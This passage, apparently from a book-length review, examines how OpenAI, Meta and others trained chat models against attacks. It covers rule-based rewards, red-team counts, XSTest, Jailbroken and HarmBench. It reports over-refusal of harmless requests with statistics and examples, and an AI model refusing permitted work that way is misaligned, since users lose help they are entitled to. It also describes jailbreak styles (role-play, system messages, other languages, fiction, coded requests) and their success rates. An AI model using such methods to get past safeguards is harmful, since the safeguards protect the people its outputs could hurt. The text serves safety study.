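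To make the model more robust, OpenAI also had labelers try to get around the behavior it wanted from the launch model and rank the resulting answers. The card describes these labelers as separate from the outside experts. Their rankings resemble Anthropic's red-team comparisons, except that OpenAI's labelers were trying to defeat specific refusals.

These rankings are the part of GPT-4's training that bears most directly on jailbreaks, and OpenAI described them in two sentences. It wrote that training on the data "improves model robustness but does not fully solve the problem", but published no measurement of the improvement. It printed two jailbreaks that still worked on the launch version, one using role-play and the other using the system message, a field in which developers tell the model how to behave. It described the system-message jailbreak as one of the most effective methods at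 the time.

### Results against GPT-3.5

OpenAI reported three main safety results, all relative to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT:

- GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content.
- It followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical questions, 29% more often.
- It produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

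The first result is an 82% reduction relative to GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 would have responded to 7.2% of disallowed requests if GPT-3.5 had responded to 40%, or 1.8% if GPT-3.5 had responded to 10%. OpenAI shows the actual rates only as bars in a chart. The second result is also ambiguous. Starting from 50%, a "29%" improvement could mean 64.5% or, if OpenAI was counting percentage points, 79%. OpenAI calls the test prompts challenging but does not explain who wrote them or whether any came from the red-teamers.

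The toxicity result is a ninefold improvement, with clear figures for both sides of the comparison. But the test, RealToxicityPrompts, only has a model continue sentence fragments from the web. Ganguli and colleagues' results suggest caution about such tests, which can overstate how well a model resists an attacker in conversation.

None of the three results isolates the effect of the safety training. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 before either received safety training, and OpenAI had also filtered inappropriate erotic text out of GPT-4's initial training data. A comparison between GPT-4-early and the launch version would have been more informative, and OpenAI did publish examples from both. In one set of seven harmful requests, the launch version refused six and answered the seventh with a toned-down antisemitic statement. OpenAI chose the examples by hand, so they can't be used to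 estimate a refusal rate.

### What OpenAI withheld

Even a comparison of the two versions would have combined the effects of many changes. Measuring what the red-team data contributed would have required training two models that differed only in whether they used it, and OpenAI published no such experiment. It also did not disclose how many prompts the experts supplied, how many rankings the labelers made, what weights it used for the RBRMs, or how often any kind of jailbreak succeeded.

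OpenAI withheld other basic facts too, including GPT-4's size and how OpenAI had built the dataset, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Safety is a good reason not to publish prompts that still work, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of prompts or the success rate for each type of attack, because an attacker could do little with either. By early 2025 OpenAI was publishing jailbreak evaluations, as in its *GPT-4.5 System Card*.

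OpenAI has revised the GPT-4 card since March 2023, so the current copy is not purely a record of that month. It describes requests for images that GPT-4 refused in plain English but sometimes carried out when they were written in code. The images came from DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released later that year. OpenAI credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with first identifying the problem publicly. The passage is therefore evidence of a failure found after the launch by someone outside the original testing.

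### The 2024 account of rule-based rewards

In 2024, OpenAI published experiments on a more detailed version of the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues). OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company had used such rewards since GPT-4's launch. The paper's experiments used a simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so they do not reproduce GPT-4's training.

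Mu and colleagues replaced the single choice among classes with many yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. It is easier for a model to decide whether an answer contains an apology than to apply a long policy all at once. The statements also combine into five broader classes, from ideal to disallowed, which have probabilities of their own. The total reward is:

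R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness. Each φ is one of the probabilities, and each w is its weight. There are 20 such terms for requests the model should firmly refuse, 23 for those it should refuse more gently, such as requests about self-harm, and 18 for those it should answer.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each prompt, typically one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. The policy determines how these should rank. For each pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the loss is:

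max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

Consider again the man who wants to read his ex-girlfriend's messages, with numbers that are also invented. Suppose the helpfulness score is 1.5 for spying instructions and 0.2 for a short refusal, and the weights are −1.5 for "contains disallowed content" and 0.8 for "refuses". The grader gives these two statements probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02 for the instructions, and 0.01 and 0.98 for the refusal. The total scores are then about 0.09 for the instructions and 0.97 for the refusal. The refusal leads by 0.88, so the loss is 0.12, and fitting will adjust the weights slightly to widen the lead.

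Once the better answer scores a full point higher than the worse one, the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the weights. An ordinary reward model's loss has no such limit, which helps keep the rules from overwhelming the helpfulness score here. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### Rules compared with human feedback

Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 conversations for safety training. Researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand, to improve the grader's instructions. For comparison, they trained another model on ratings from experienced annotators, who scored four answers to each of the same prompts. A third model had helpfulness training only. Researchers who knew the policy well then judged answers from all three without knowing which model had written them:

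| Safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and weights them equally. The model trained with rule-based rewards scores highest, but the model with no safety training scores higher than the one trained on human ratings. Someone worried mainly about attackers would probably reject that ranking.

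A separate test on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot users shows a difference in safety that the combined score obscures. By Mu and colleagues' own measure, 4.0% of the rule-trained model's answers were unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings and 30.7% for the one without safety training. Two other automated checks put the rate at about 1% for the human-trained model and between 4% and 5% for the rule-trained model. The rules greatly reduced false refusals but allowed more harmful answers than human ratings did.

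The human ratings may also have been worse than what people can provide. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the mix of answers the annotators had rated. Only a third of the safe requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance was enough to make the assistant refuse safe requests, even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's comparisons. The researchers added more bad refusals and trained again, and the table shows the corrected model. Better data collection from the start might have narrowed the gap further.

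A similar imbalance may help explain the false refusals in Anthropic's early assistants. A rule-based reward avoids the problem because it penalizes a false refusal whenever the assistant produces one during training. Rules also prevent some idiosyncratic judgments by annotators. In another OpenAI experiment, some annotators favored answers that gave people considering self-harm an American hotline number, which would have been useless outside the United States.

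The method needs a capable grader. On the hand-labeled answers, the largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. Larger graders also led to fewer false refusals in the experiments. Raising the share of training prompts that the assistant should refuse made it safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Using more safety prompts overall made it safer with only a slight increase in false refusals.

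Mu and colleagues released code and disclosed most of what the GPT-4 card had left out about the reward: the equation, the way to fit the weights, the amount of data and the effect of removing individual steps. But they gathered their safety prompts with automated moderation tools, and they did not test what expert attacks or the labelers' circumvention rankings add. One of their published examples is a long role-play jailbreak asking for malicious code. The model without safety training wrote the code, and both safety-trained models refused. They did not report a success rate for such jailbreaks.

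## Llama 2-Chat: adversarial safety data and repeated red teaming, July 2023

Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat assistants with up to 70 billion parameters, in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) discloses details that OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4 four months earlier, including the reward formula, the rough amount of safety data and how often red-teamers found failures. It also reports two experiments on what adversarial data adds to training.

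### Attacks by topic and style

Meta had its annotators vary their adversarial prompts by topic and style of attack. The topics were crime, hateful or self-destructive behavior, and unqualified advice about medicine, money or the law. The styles included role-play, false premises, appeals to authority, misspelling, metaphor and languages other than English. Anthropic had left the style to its workers, and some styles never came up. Meta's list of styles made such gaps less likely, although it was limited to styles that someone at Meta had already thought of.

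Candidates for the annotation work had to pass four tests, one of which required their judgments of answers to match those of Meta's own team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Anthropic had not screened its workers for agreement. Meta's labels are therefore probably more consistent, but they reflect one company's idea of harm more than a crowd's.

The first safety data consisted of demonstrations, in which an annotator wrote an attack and then the answer the model should give. The answer was supposed to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and add further information if possible. If the attack was a question about how to go a week without food before a wedding, the annotator might ask whether the person felt faint, explain what fasting does to the body, and suggest a tailor. Such answers are closer to Anthropic's "hostage negotiator" than to the bare apology in OpenAI's rubric.

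Meta switched to RLHF after collecting a few thousand safety demonstrations, because the model had quickly learned to give safe answers and these were often more detailed than an average annotator's. Touvron and colleagues add that RLHF may also make the model more robust to jailbreaks, but they support this only by citing Bai and colleagues, who had written that they studied average behavior and did not address worst-case robustness. Meta published no success rate for jailbreaks before or after RLHF.

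### Comparisons collected in weekly batches

For the safety comparisons, an annotator wrote an attack, read two answers from different versions of the model, and picked the safer one under Meta's guidelines, whereas Anthropic's red-team workers had picked the more harmful one. Meta's annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe:

| Pair of answers | Share of safety comparisons |
|---|---|
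| Chosen answer safe, other answer unsafe | 18% |
| Both safe | 47% |
| Both unsafe | 35% |

Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In about a third of the comparisons, the preferred answer was still only the less harmful of two bad ones. Chehbouni and colleagues audited Anthropic's published data and put the corresponding share there at 43.7%, though they used their own definition of harm.

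Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons and kept retraining the models. In later weeks, annotators were therefore attacking an assistant that had already learned from earlier attacks, as DeepMind's participants had done with Sparrow. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, for a total of 1.4 million covering both helpfulness and safety. The RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that this data had cost Meta at least $8 million in *Llama 2*, an analysis published in the newsletter Interconnects the week of the release. Touvron and colleagues don't give weekly figures for the safety comparisons alone, so it is unclear how many of the attacks targeted the later versions.

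### A separate reward model for safety

Bai and colleagues had found that helpfulness data and harmlessness data conflict when used to train a reward model, so Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained one model for each. The safety reward model learned from all of Meta's safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's published harmlessness comparisons. In many of Anthropic's comparisons, raters had preferred a confused answer to a harmful one. The remaining tenth of the training data was helpfulness data, which improved the model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. Meta saw no sign that outside data made its reward models worse.

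Meta also changed the loss. For each comparison it subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is large when the annotator strongly preferred one answer and zero when the two were about equal. If the preferred answer's score leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 without a margin. A margin of 1 makes that lead count as only one point and raises the loss to 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Anthropic had given clear and slight preferences equal weight. The margin improved average accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by only about half a percentage point.

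Meta's second change, which made more difference, was to add a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. With a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of unsafe answers the model caught rose from 73% to 90.4%.

When one answer was safe and the other was not, the finished safety model agreed with the annotator 94.3% of the time. Agreement fell to 57% when both answers were safe and 60% when both were unsafe, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model could recognize a violation but was poor at telling a thoughtful safe answer from a curt one, so training an assistant on its scores would have done little to favor the thoughtful answer.

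### Switching between two scores

In the PPO stage of training, Meta gave each answer one of the two scores:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases

DeepMind and OpenAI had each added their scores together, but Meta's rule uses only one score for each answer. The table shows how this works for three prompts with two possible answers each. The scores for the refusal to the car dealer and the explanation of the Ponzi scheme come from Touvron and colleagues. The other scores and all the tags are invented.

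| Prompt and answer | Tagged as risky | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer wants to cheat customers: refusal | Yes | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Car dealer wants to cheat customers: list of tricks | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Wedding toast: warm | No | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Wedding toast: humiliates the groom | No | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| How Ponzi schemes work: full explanation | No | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
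| How Ponzi schemes work: refusal | No | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The car dealer's prompt has a safety tag, so the rule uses the safety scores, and the refusal scores much higher. The wedding toast prompt has no tag, but the cruel version's safety score is 0.08, below the 0.15 threshold, so the rule uses that score instead of its high helpfulness score.

The rule fails in the third case, the explanation of the Ponzi scheme, which Meta printed as an example of an unsafe answer with a high helpfulness score. Its safety score of 0.21 is low but above the cutoff. Without a tag, the answer therefore gets a reward of 0.98 and the refusal gets 0.20, so training makes the unsafe answer more likely. This mistake does little harm because an encyclopedia would explain Ponzi schemes in much the same way, but a more harmful answer with the same scores would get the same reward.

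The cutoff also creates a sudden jump in reward. An answer to an untagged prompt with a safety score of 0.14 keeps that score as its reward, while one with 0.16 might receive 0.9 for helpfulness. During PPO, the model could therefore learn to raise its reward by wording the same harmful content slightly more mildly.

On Meta's adversarial test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low (a recall of 0.55). If these rates hold, about 45 of every 100 unsafe answers to an untagged attack will receive the helpfulness score. The 0.5 cutoff would miss only about 10 of the 100, but it would flag more safe answers.

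Meta measured the cutoff's precision on prompts that people had written as attacks, but the cutoff affects only untagged prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. Its precision on those may be much lower. If the test set had the same mix of answers as the safety comparisons, 44% of its answers were unsafe, and about 5% of the safe ones scored below 0.15. If the same error rates held for 1,000 answers to ordinary prompts, 10 of them unsafe, the rule would catch five or six of the unsafe answers and wrongly penalize about 50 safe ones. The safety model may make fewer mistakes on ordinary prompts, but Meta gives no figure for them.

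Meta then converted the scores to log-odds, rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. A divergence of 100 would therefore reduce the reward by 1 or 0.5, compared with 0.1 for Anthropic's assistant. These reductions are large relative to the typical spread of rewards, so the penalty could restrain training much more than Anthropic's had.

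Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, using only rejection sampling through the fourth and introducing PPO after that. For rejection sampling, the largest model generated the answers, and Meta trained both it and the smaller models on the selected ones.

### Context distillation, with a filter

Meta also used context distillation on adversarial prompts, adding an instruction such as one to be a responsible and safe assistant. Because annotators had labeled attacks by topic, Meta could also supply a template for the kind of answer it wanted. For misinformation, the template was to correct the false claim and then give evidence. These templates raised safety scores more than a general instruction did.

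The instructions could also make good answers worse. In one published example, someone asked why people assumed they liked fried chicken. The model explained the stereotype without distillation, but with it lectured the user about making assumptions. Touvron and colleagues therefore restricted the technique to adversarial prompts and kept a distilled answer only when the safety model scored it higher than the original.

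This filter depends on the safety model, which could also favor overcautious answers. When a user asked about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert, one version of the assistant gave advice about consent and hygiene. The safety model scored that reply 0.92, compared with 0.53 for an answer that treated the name as a food but described the wrong dish.

### Two experiments with adversarial data

In the first experiment, Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts in RLHF and one without. On adversarial test prompts, the first version had higher safety scores and far fewer answers with scores near zero. On ordinary test prompts, the two versions had similar helpfulness scores.

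In the second experiment, Meta used its supervised fine-tuning recipe to train six models, each on about 900,000 helpfulness samples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety samples. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. These results may not carry over exactly to PPO, since the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning.

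These experiments come closer than anything OpenAI published to isolating the effect of adversarial data. But Meta's own reward models produced all the scores, and the test prompts came from the same annotation batches as the training data. If the safety model wrongly scores harmful answers to some kind of attack as safe, both experiments count those answers as successes. Bai and colleagues' test with two reward models had a similar limitation.

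Meta checked its reward models against human judgment. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the models' scores generally rose with the ratings. Meta also scored its assistants with a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that the two sets of scores were diverging. These checks make it likely that much of the improvement was real for familiar attacks, but they provide little evidence about new kinds. Meta had asked for attacks in several styles, so it could have left one style, such as role-play, out of training and tested the model on that style alone, but it reports no such test.

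The flat helpfulness score also hides a change in how the models answered more delicate requests. One of Meta's examples is a request for harsh jokes to use at a comedy roast:

| Share of safety data | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Insults, followed by a warning not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Milder insults and a similar warning | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal, then some gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
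| 50% | A refusal and advice about humor | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Much the same as at 50% | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Nearly all of the gain in safety came with the first 25% of the safety data, when the user was still getting some jokes. With more safety data, the jokes disappeared and the safety score hardly changed. The example shows how an assistant can become less useful on requests that look risky without lowering its average score on ordinary ones, but Meta picked it by hand, so it doesn't show what amount of safety data is best.

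### Red teaming measured by the hour

Meta had more than 350 people red-team the models over several months. The group included employees, contractors and outside vendors, with specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and creative writing. Each person joined a team focused on one type of risk or attack, saw a few examples, and labeled the resulting dialogues by topic and severity. They could write in any language but only tried to get harmful output in English.

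The red-teamers found that some early versions remarked that a request was inappropriate and then fulfilled it. Creative-writing tasks and positive language also drew out responses that the models had refused to give when asked directly. Meta used data from each exercise for fine-tuning and reward-model training, then had people attack the next version.

Touvron and colleagues tracked progress by counting how many prompts per red-teamer per hour drew a violating answer. They call this number the model's robustness, although a lower number means a more robust model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of red teaming, or from about one successful prompt every 33 minutes to about one every 133 minutes.

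This is close to the kind of measurement Redwood Research had used, because it accounts for the attacker's effort. If successes came at a steady rate, an attacker's chance of finding at least one in an hour would have dropped from 83% to 36%, but the chance over an eight-hour day would still have been 97%. In *Llama We Doing This Again?* (2023), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the drop progress but thought the later model was still unsafe.

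The fall in violations is hard to interpret because Touvron and colleagues do not report how many people took part in each round, whether they were equally skilled, or how many prompts they wrote. If later red-teamers had spent more time on each dialogue, the number would have fallen even if the model had not improved. The measure also counts severe and mild violations equally, and counts ten near-copies of one trick the same as ten different tricks. Meta gives the figures only for its smallest model, as an example. Other training continued between rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the red-team data alone.

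Meta also tested new models with prompts that had worked on the previous version, and on average a new model resisted about 90% of them. This confirms that Meta fixed most of the failures its red-teamers reported, but it had also trained on data from those exercises, so some of the resistance may be specific to those prompts. An attacker can rephrase a prompt that has stopped working, as Nathan Labenz says he did with GPT-4 Turbo.

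### The 2,000-prompt evaluation

To compare Llama 2-Chat with other assistants, Meta collected 1,351 single-message attacks and 623 longer dialogues. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Meta counted an answer as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of the other assistants tested, including ChatGPT. Mowshowitz put the rates at about 4% for Llama 2-Chat and 7% for ChatGPT. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and Falcon, another openly available model, had similar violation rates, but Falcon's average rating was lower, at 3.88 against 4.45. Falcon's violation rate was low partly because it gave answers of one or two sentences, which left less room for violations but also made it less helpful.

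Raters agreed closely about Llama 2-Chat's answers, so its low violation rate probably isn't due to chance differences between raters. But the choice of prompts or guidelines could still have affected the rate. Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards are "likely to be biased towards" Llama 2-Chat, which was trained on the same company's idea of a safe answer, while the other assistants were trained under different rules.

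Many of the published test prompts are also mild for adversarial prompts. They include questions about buying a car while in debt, making money from options, and finding out whether one has cancer. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations when giving unqualified advice, sometimes because it omitted a disclaimer, such as a statement that it was not a professional. A missing disclaimer and a usable plan for a crime can each count as one violation, so the overall rate doesn't indicate how serious the failures were.

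All the assistants did worse in longer dialogues than on single messages. Meta fixed these dialogues in advance and rated the model's final answer, so nobody could adapt an attack to what the assistant had just said. A rate of about 4% on such a test is consistent with the hourly red-team figure, since a person who can try again and change approach needs only one success.

### The cost in false refusals

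Touvron and colleagues measured false refusals directly, which Anthropic had not done for its 2022 assistants. They trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on answers from the second experiment's models. On the helpfulness test set, false refusals rose from one to eight as the amount of safety data increased. Eight was about 0.05% of the test set, which implies roughly 16,000 prompts.

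They then tried 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but contained alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. False refusals on these prompts rose from 15% to 27% (about 57 prompts) with the full safety data. That was more than 500 times the rate on the helpfulness test set, where only eight of 16,000 answers were refusals. These were too few to noticeably change the average, which helps explain why the helpfulness score had stayed flat.

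Mowshowitz rejected the 0.05% false-refusal figure as absurd, arguing that even people could not separate safe requests from unsafe ones so accurately. A reader replied that the figure covered only the helpfulness dataset, where it might well be true. The reply seems right, but the figure then shows little about how the model handles safe requests that resemble attacks. Few ordinary requests do, so a model could refuse almost all of those and still have a very low rate of false refusals overall.

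*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test from outside Meta. The researchers wrote 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or steal a car in a video game, then changed them slightly to make 200 unsafe ones. Three of the researchers labeled the answers by hand and agreed at least 93% of the time. In the table, a partial refusal is an answer that both refuses and helps, such as one that objects to "killing time" and then suggests things to do at the airport.

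| Model | Safe questions: refused | Safe questions: partly refused | Unsafe questions: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Meta's system prompt instructed the model to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. Removing it cut full refusals of safe questions by 24 percentage points, but full refusals of unsafe ones by only two. Llama 2-Chat did not fully comply with any unsafe question, with or without the prompt. After criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others, Meta stopped using the system prompt by default.

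Without the system prompt, Llama 2-Chat still refused or partly refused nearly 30% of the safe questions, so much of the caution came from training. GPT-4 refused the unsafe questions just as often and the safe ones much less often, so the extra caution does not seem necessary for refusing plain harmful requests, though GPT-4 was also more capable.

Röttger and colleagues think that Llama 2-Chat had learned to refuse in response to particular words. If "killing" nearly always appeared in harmful requests during safety training, the model could learn to refuse any prompt containing it. Meta's researchers had noticed the same problem with words such as "bomb". OpenAI had tried to prevent this by training on harmless near-copies of disallowed requests. Meta wrote similar borderline prompts, but describes using them only for testing. Meta has not published the training data, so outsiders can't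 use it to check Röttger and colleagues' explanation.

Some of this caution may also be useful. Even without its system prompt, Llama 2-Chat refused 60% of the safe questions about violent or illegal acts in settings such as games, sports and films. Röttger and colleagues note that refusing requests set in fiction can block simple jailbreaks that present a harmful request as a story. An assistant that can't tell a real game from a pretext will either refuse some safe requests or answer some harmful ones. Meta's red-teamers had used creative writing to get past refusals, and training on those attacks could have made the model more likely to refuse requests involving fiction in general, though nobody has shown that it did.

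XSTest's questions are short, in English, and designed to make models fail, so 38% does not estimate how often ordinary users met a refusal. The 99.5% does not measure resistance to attack either, because the unsafe questions are plain, undisguised single sentences. Röttger and colleagues wrote them mainly to catch models that comply with everything.

### Weights without the safety data

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat in three sizes, along with code and a guide to responsible use. The license allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time to red-team it. Interconnects pointed out that this version had also looked less safe than the others in Meta's evaluation, for unclear reasons.

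Meta released Llama 2-Chat without the demonstrations, safety comparisons, red-team dialogues or reward models. Outsiders can therefore run any attack they like on the model, but they can't check whether Meta had already trained it on something similar. In 2022, Anthropic had published its red-team attacks but kept its models private, so outsiders can examine what people tried but can't attack the assistant trained on those attacks.

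Mowshowitz objected that Meta's red-teamers had attacked the models only by writing prompts, whereas anyone who downloaded the released weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals. Meta would have no reliable way to fix copies already downloaded. One reader of his essay reported that "uncensored" versions were already easy to find, and expected that people with no bad intentions would turn to them because of false refusals.

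## What tests outside the developers' own prompts found

None of the four developers measured how much training on earlier attacks increased the time people needed to break a model. Meta came closest by counting violations per hour, but its models also received other training between rounds. Redwood Research tested this effect in a controlled experiment in 2022, on a system much simpler than a chat assistant.

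### Twice as long to find a failure

Ziegler and colleagues used a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a character. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing passages that it accepted even though someone got hurt in them.

Redwood trained its first classifier on 166,210 labeled excerpts, then collected three batches of attacks. Contractors wrote the first batch by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks to make the second. Contractors wrote the third using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Redwood trained a new classifier after adding each batch. It removed one ordinary excerpt for every attack it added, so the training set stayed the same size.

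In the main test, contractors attacked all four classifiers with the tool. Redwood assigned the classifiers at random each day and didn't tell contractors which one they had. Training on all three batches doubled the time per successful attack. A smaller test, with and without the tool, gave these averages:

| Time to find a failure | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
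| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 44-minute average has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, and even 31 is well above the first classifier's 20. At these averages, a contractor working eight hours without the tool would find 24 failures in the first classifier and about 11 in the last.

Training on one kind of attack gave some protection against another. A classifier took longer to break with the tool even when the only attacks in its training data were hand-written. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, which suggests training had removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

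The remaining failures also looked milder. A researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. The worst one against the first classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst against the last only implied that a character's father had died. But Redwood's own researchers found more blatant failures with the tool than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently, so the mildness was partly due to how the contractors searched.

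On ordinary text, the first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so a test on ordinary text alone would have shown no benefit from training on attacks.

The classifier's task was easier than an assistant's. It had to recognize only one kind of harm, and it could reject about a quarter of harmless sentences because the story model wrote replacements. An assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would annoy nearly all its users.

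### Familiar requests in new forms

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested two released assistants, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, 16 taken from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from attacks that Anthropic had published in August 2022. The developers therefore already knew about these requests or very similar ones.

Wei and colleagues sent each request unchanged, then rewrote it using various jailbreak techniques. They could only type messages, as an ordinary user would, and they labeled the answers by hand. They also had GPT-4 write 317 new requests, kept only those that both assistants refused when asked directly, and tried the three most effective techniques on them.

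| Test | GPT-4 complied | Claude v1.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| 32 known requests, asked directly | 3% | 0% |
| 32 known requests, best single technique for each model | 94% | 84% |
| 32 known requests, any of 28 techniques | 100% | 100% |
| 317 new requests, any of three techniques | 96% | 99% |

The first row supports the developers' claims, since both assistants refused nearly every plain request. The next two rows change only the form of those requests, so they show that the assistants had not learned to refuse them regardless of form. OpenAI had itself published jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-4.

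The 100% success rate assumes an attacker who tries every technique on the list. Most techniques worked on fewer than half of the requests, and the most effective ones combined several simpler techniques. Wei and colleagues also counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so the rates measure how often refusals failed rather than how often someone got usable help.

Training a model against a known attack can make that attack much less effective. In 2022, Anthropic's staff noticed that asking their model to play a malevolent character got past its training. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had since trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. They tried four popular role-play jailbreaks from a public website. On GPT-4, three worked on 50% to 75% of the requests. On Claude, three of the four never worked and the other worked on 9%. But Claude also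 refused a harmless question when it came inside these role-plays, so it seems to have learned to refuse the jailbreak's wording whatever the request. Other techniques still got past Claude on every request.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for these failures. To illustrate both, suppose a bookseller trains an assistant never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel.

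A customer asks the assistant to fill in a catalog card that includes the heading "Murderer". Its training to follow instructions and complete documents favors writing the name, while its training to keep the secret favors leaving the space blank. Wei and colleagues call this conflict "competing objectives". The assistant may write the name even when it can identify it as a secret, because the training that favors completing the card had the stronger effect.

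Another customer asks in Welsh who did it. The underlying model learned Welsh from the internet, so it understands the question. But all the bookseller's examples of keeping the secret were in English, so the assistant may answer. This is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

To test the first explanation, Wei and colleagues altered the parts of two techniques that were supposed to create the conflict. The success rate with GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one technique and from 25% to zero for the other. A comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo supports the second explanation, because GPT-4's greater ability exposed it to new attacks. GPT-4 could read requests in one disguised form and complied with about a third of them, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not read them and so could not comply. The popular role-play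 jailbreaks, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The right fix depends on the cause of the failure. A bookseller whose assistant gives away endings in Welsh can add Welsh examples, though there will always be another language or format to cover. It is less clear that more examples would fix the catalog card failure, because the bookseller also wants the assistant to fill in cards. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not resolve such conflicts between goals, and that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training.

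They argue in part that the penalty for moving away from the starting model can favor continuing a text, as the model was first trained to do, over refusing, which it learned later. This probably mattered little in Anthropic's first assistant, because Bai and colleagues set the penalty so low that it hardly affected training. But following instructions and refusing them conflict even without the penalty, so any developer who rewards both has to decide how much each one counts.

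Wei and colleagues had no access to either company's training data and could not check which attacks it included, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, from tests that combined several known techniques.

### A common yardstick

By early 2024, researchers had published many automated attacks but had measured them in at least nine different ways. Changing only how much text a model could generate could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses under the same conditions. They wrote 510 harmful tasks, 400 of them text only, and counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do the task, even if the attempt was poor.

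The table gives success rates on the text tasks for three of the methods. The human-written jailbreaks already existed. In the last column, another language model wrote and revised each attack.

| Model | Asked directly | Human-written jailbreaks | Attacks revised by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 58% | 63% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 21% | 11% | 43% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 9% | 3% | 36% |
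| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3% | 2% | 13% |
| Claude 1 | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Claude 2 | 2% | under 1% | 2% |

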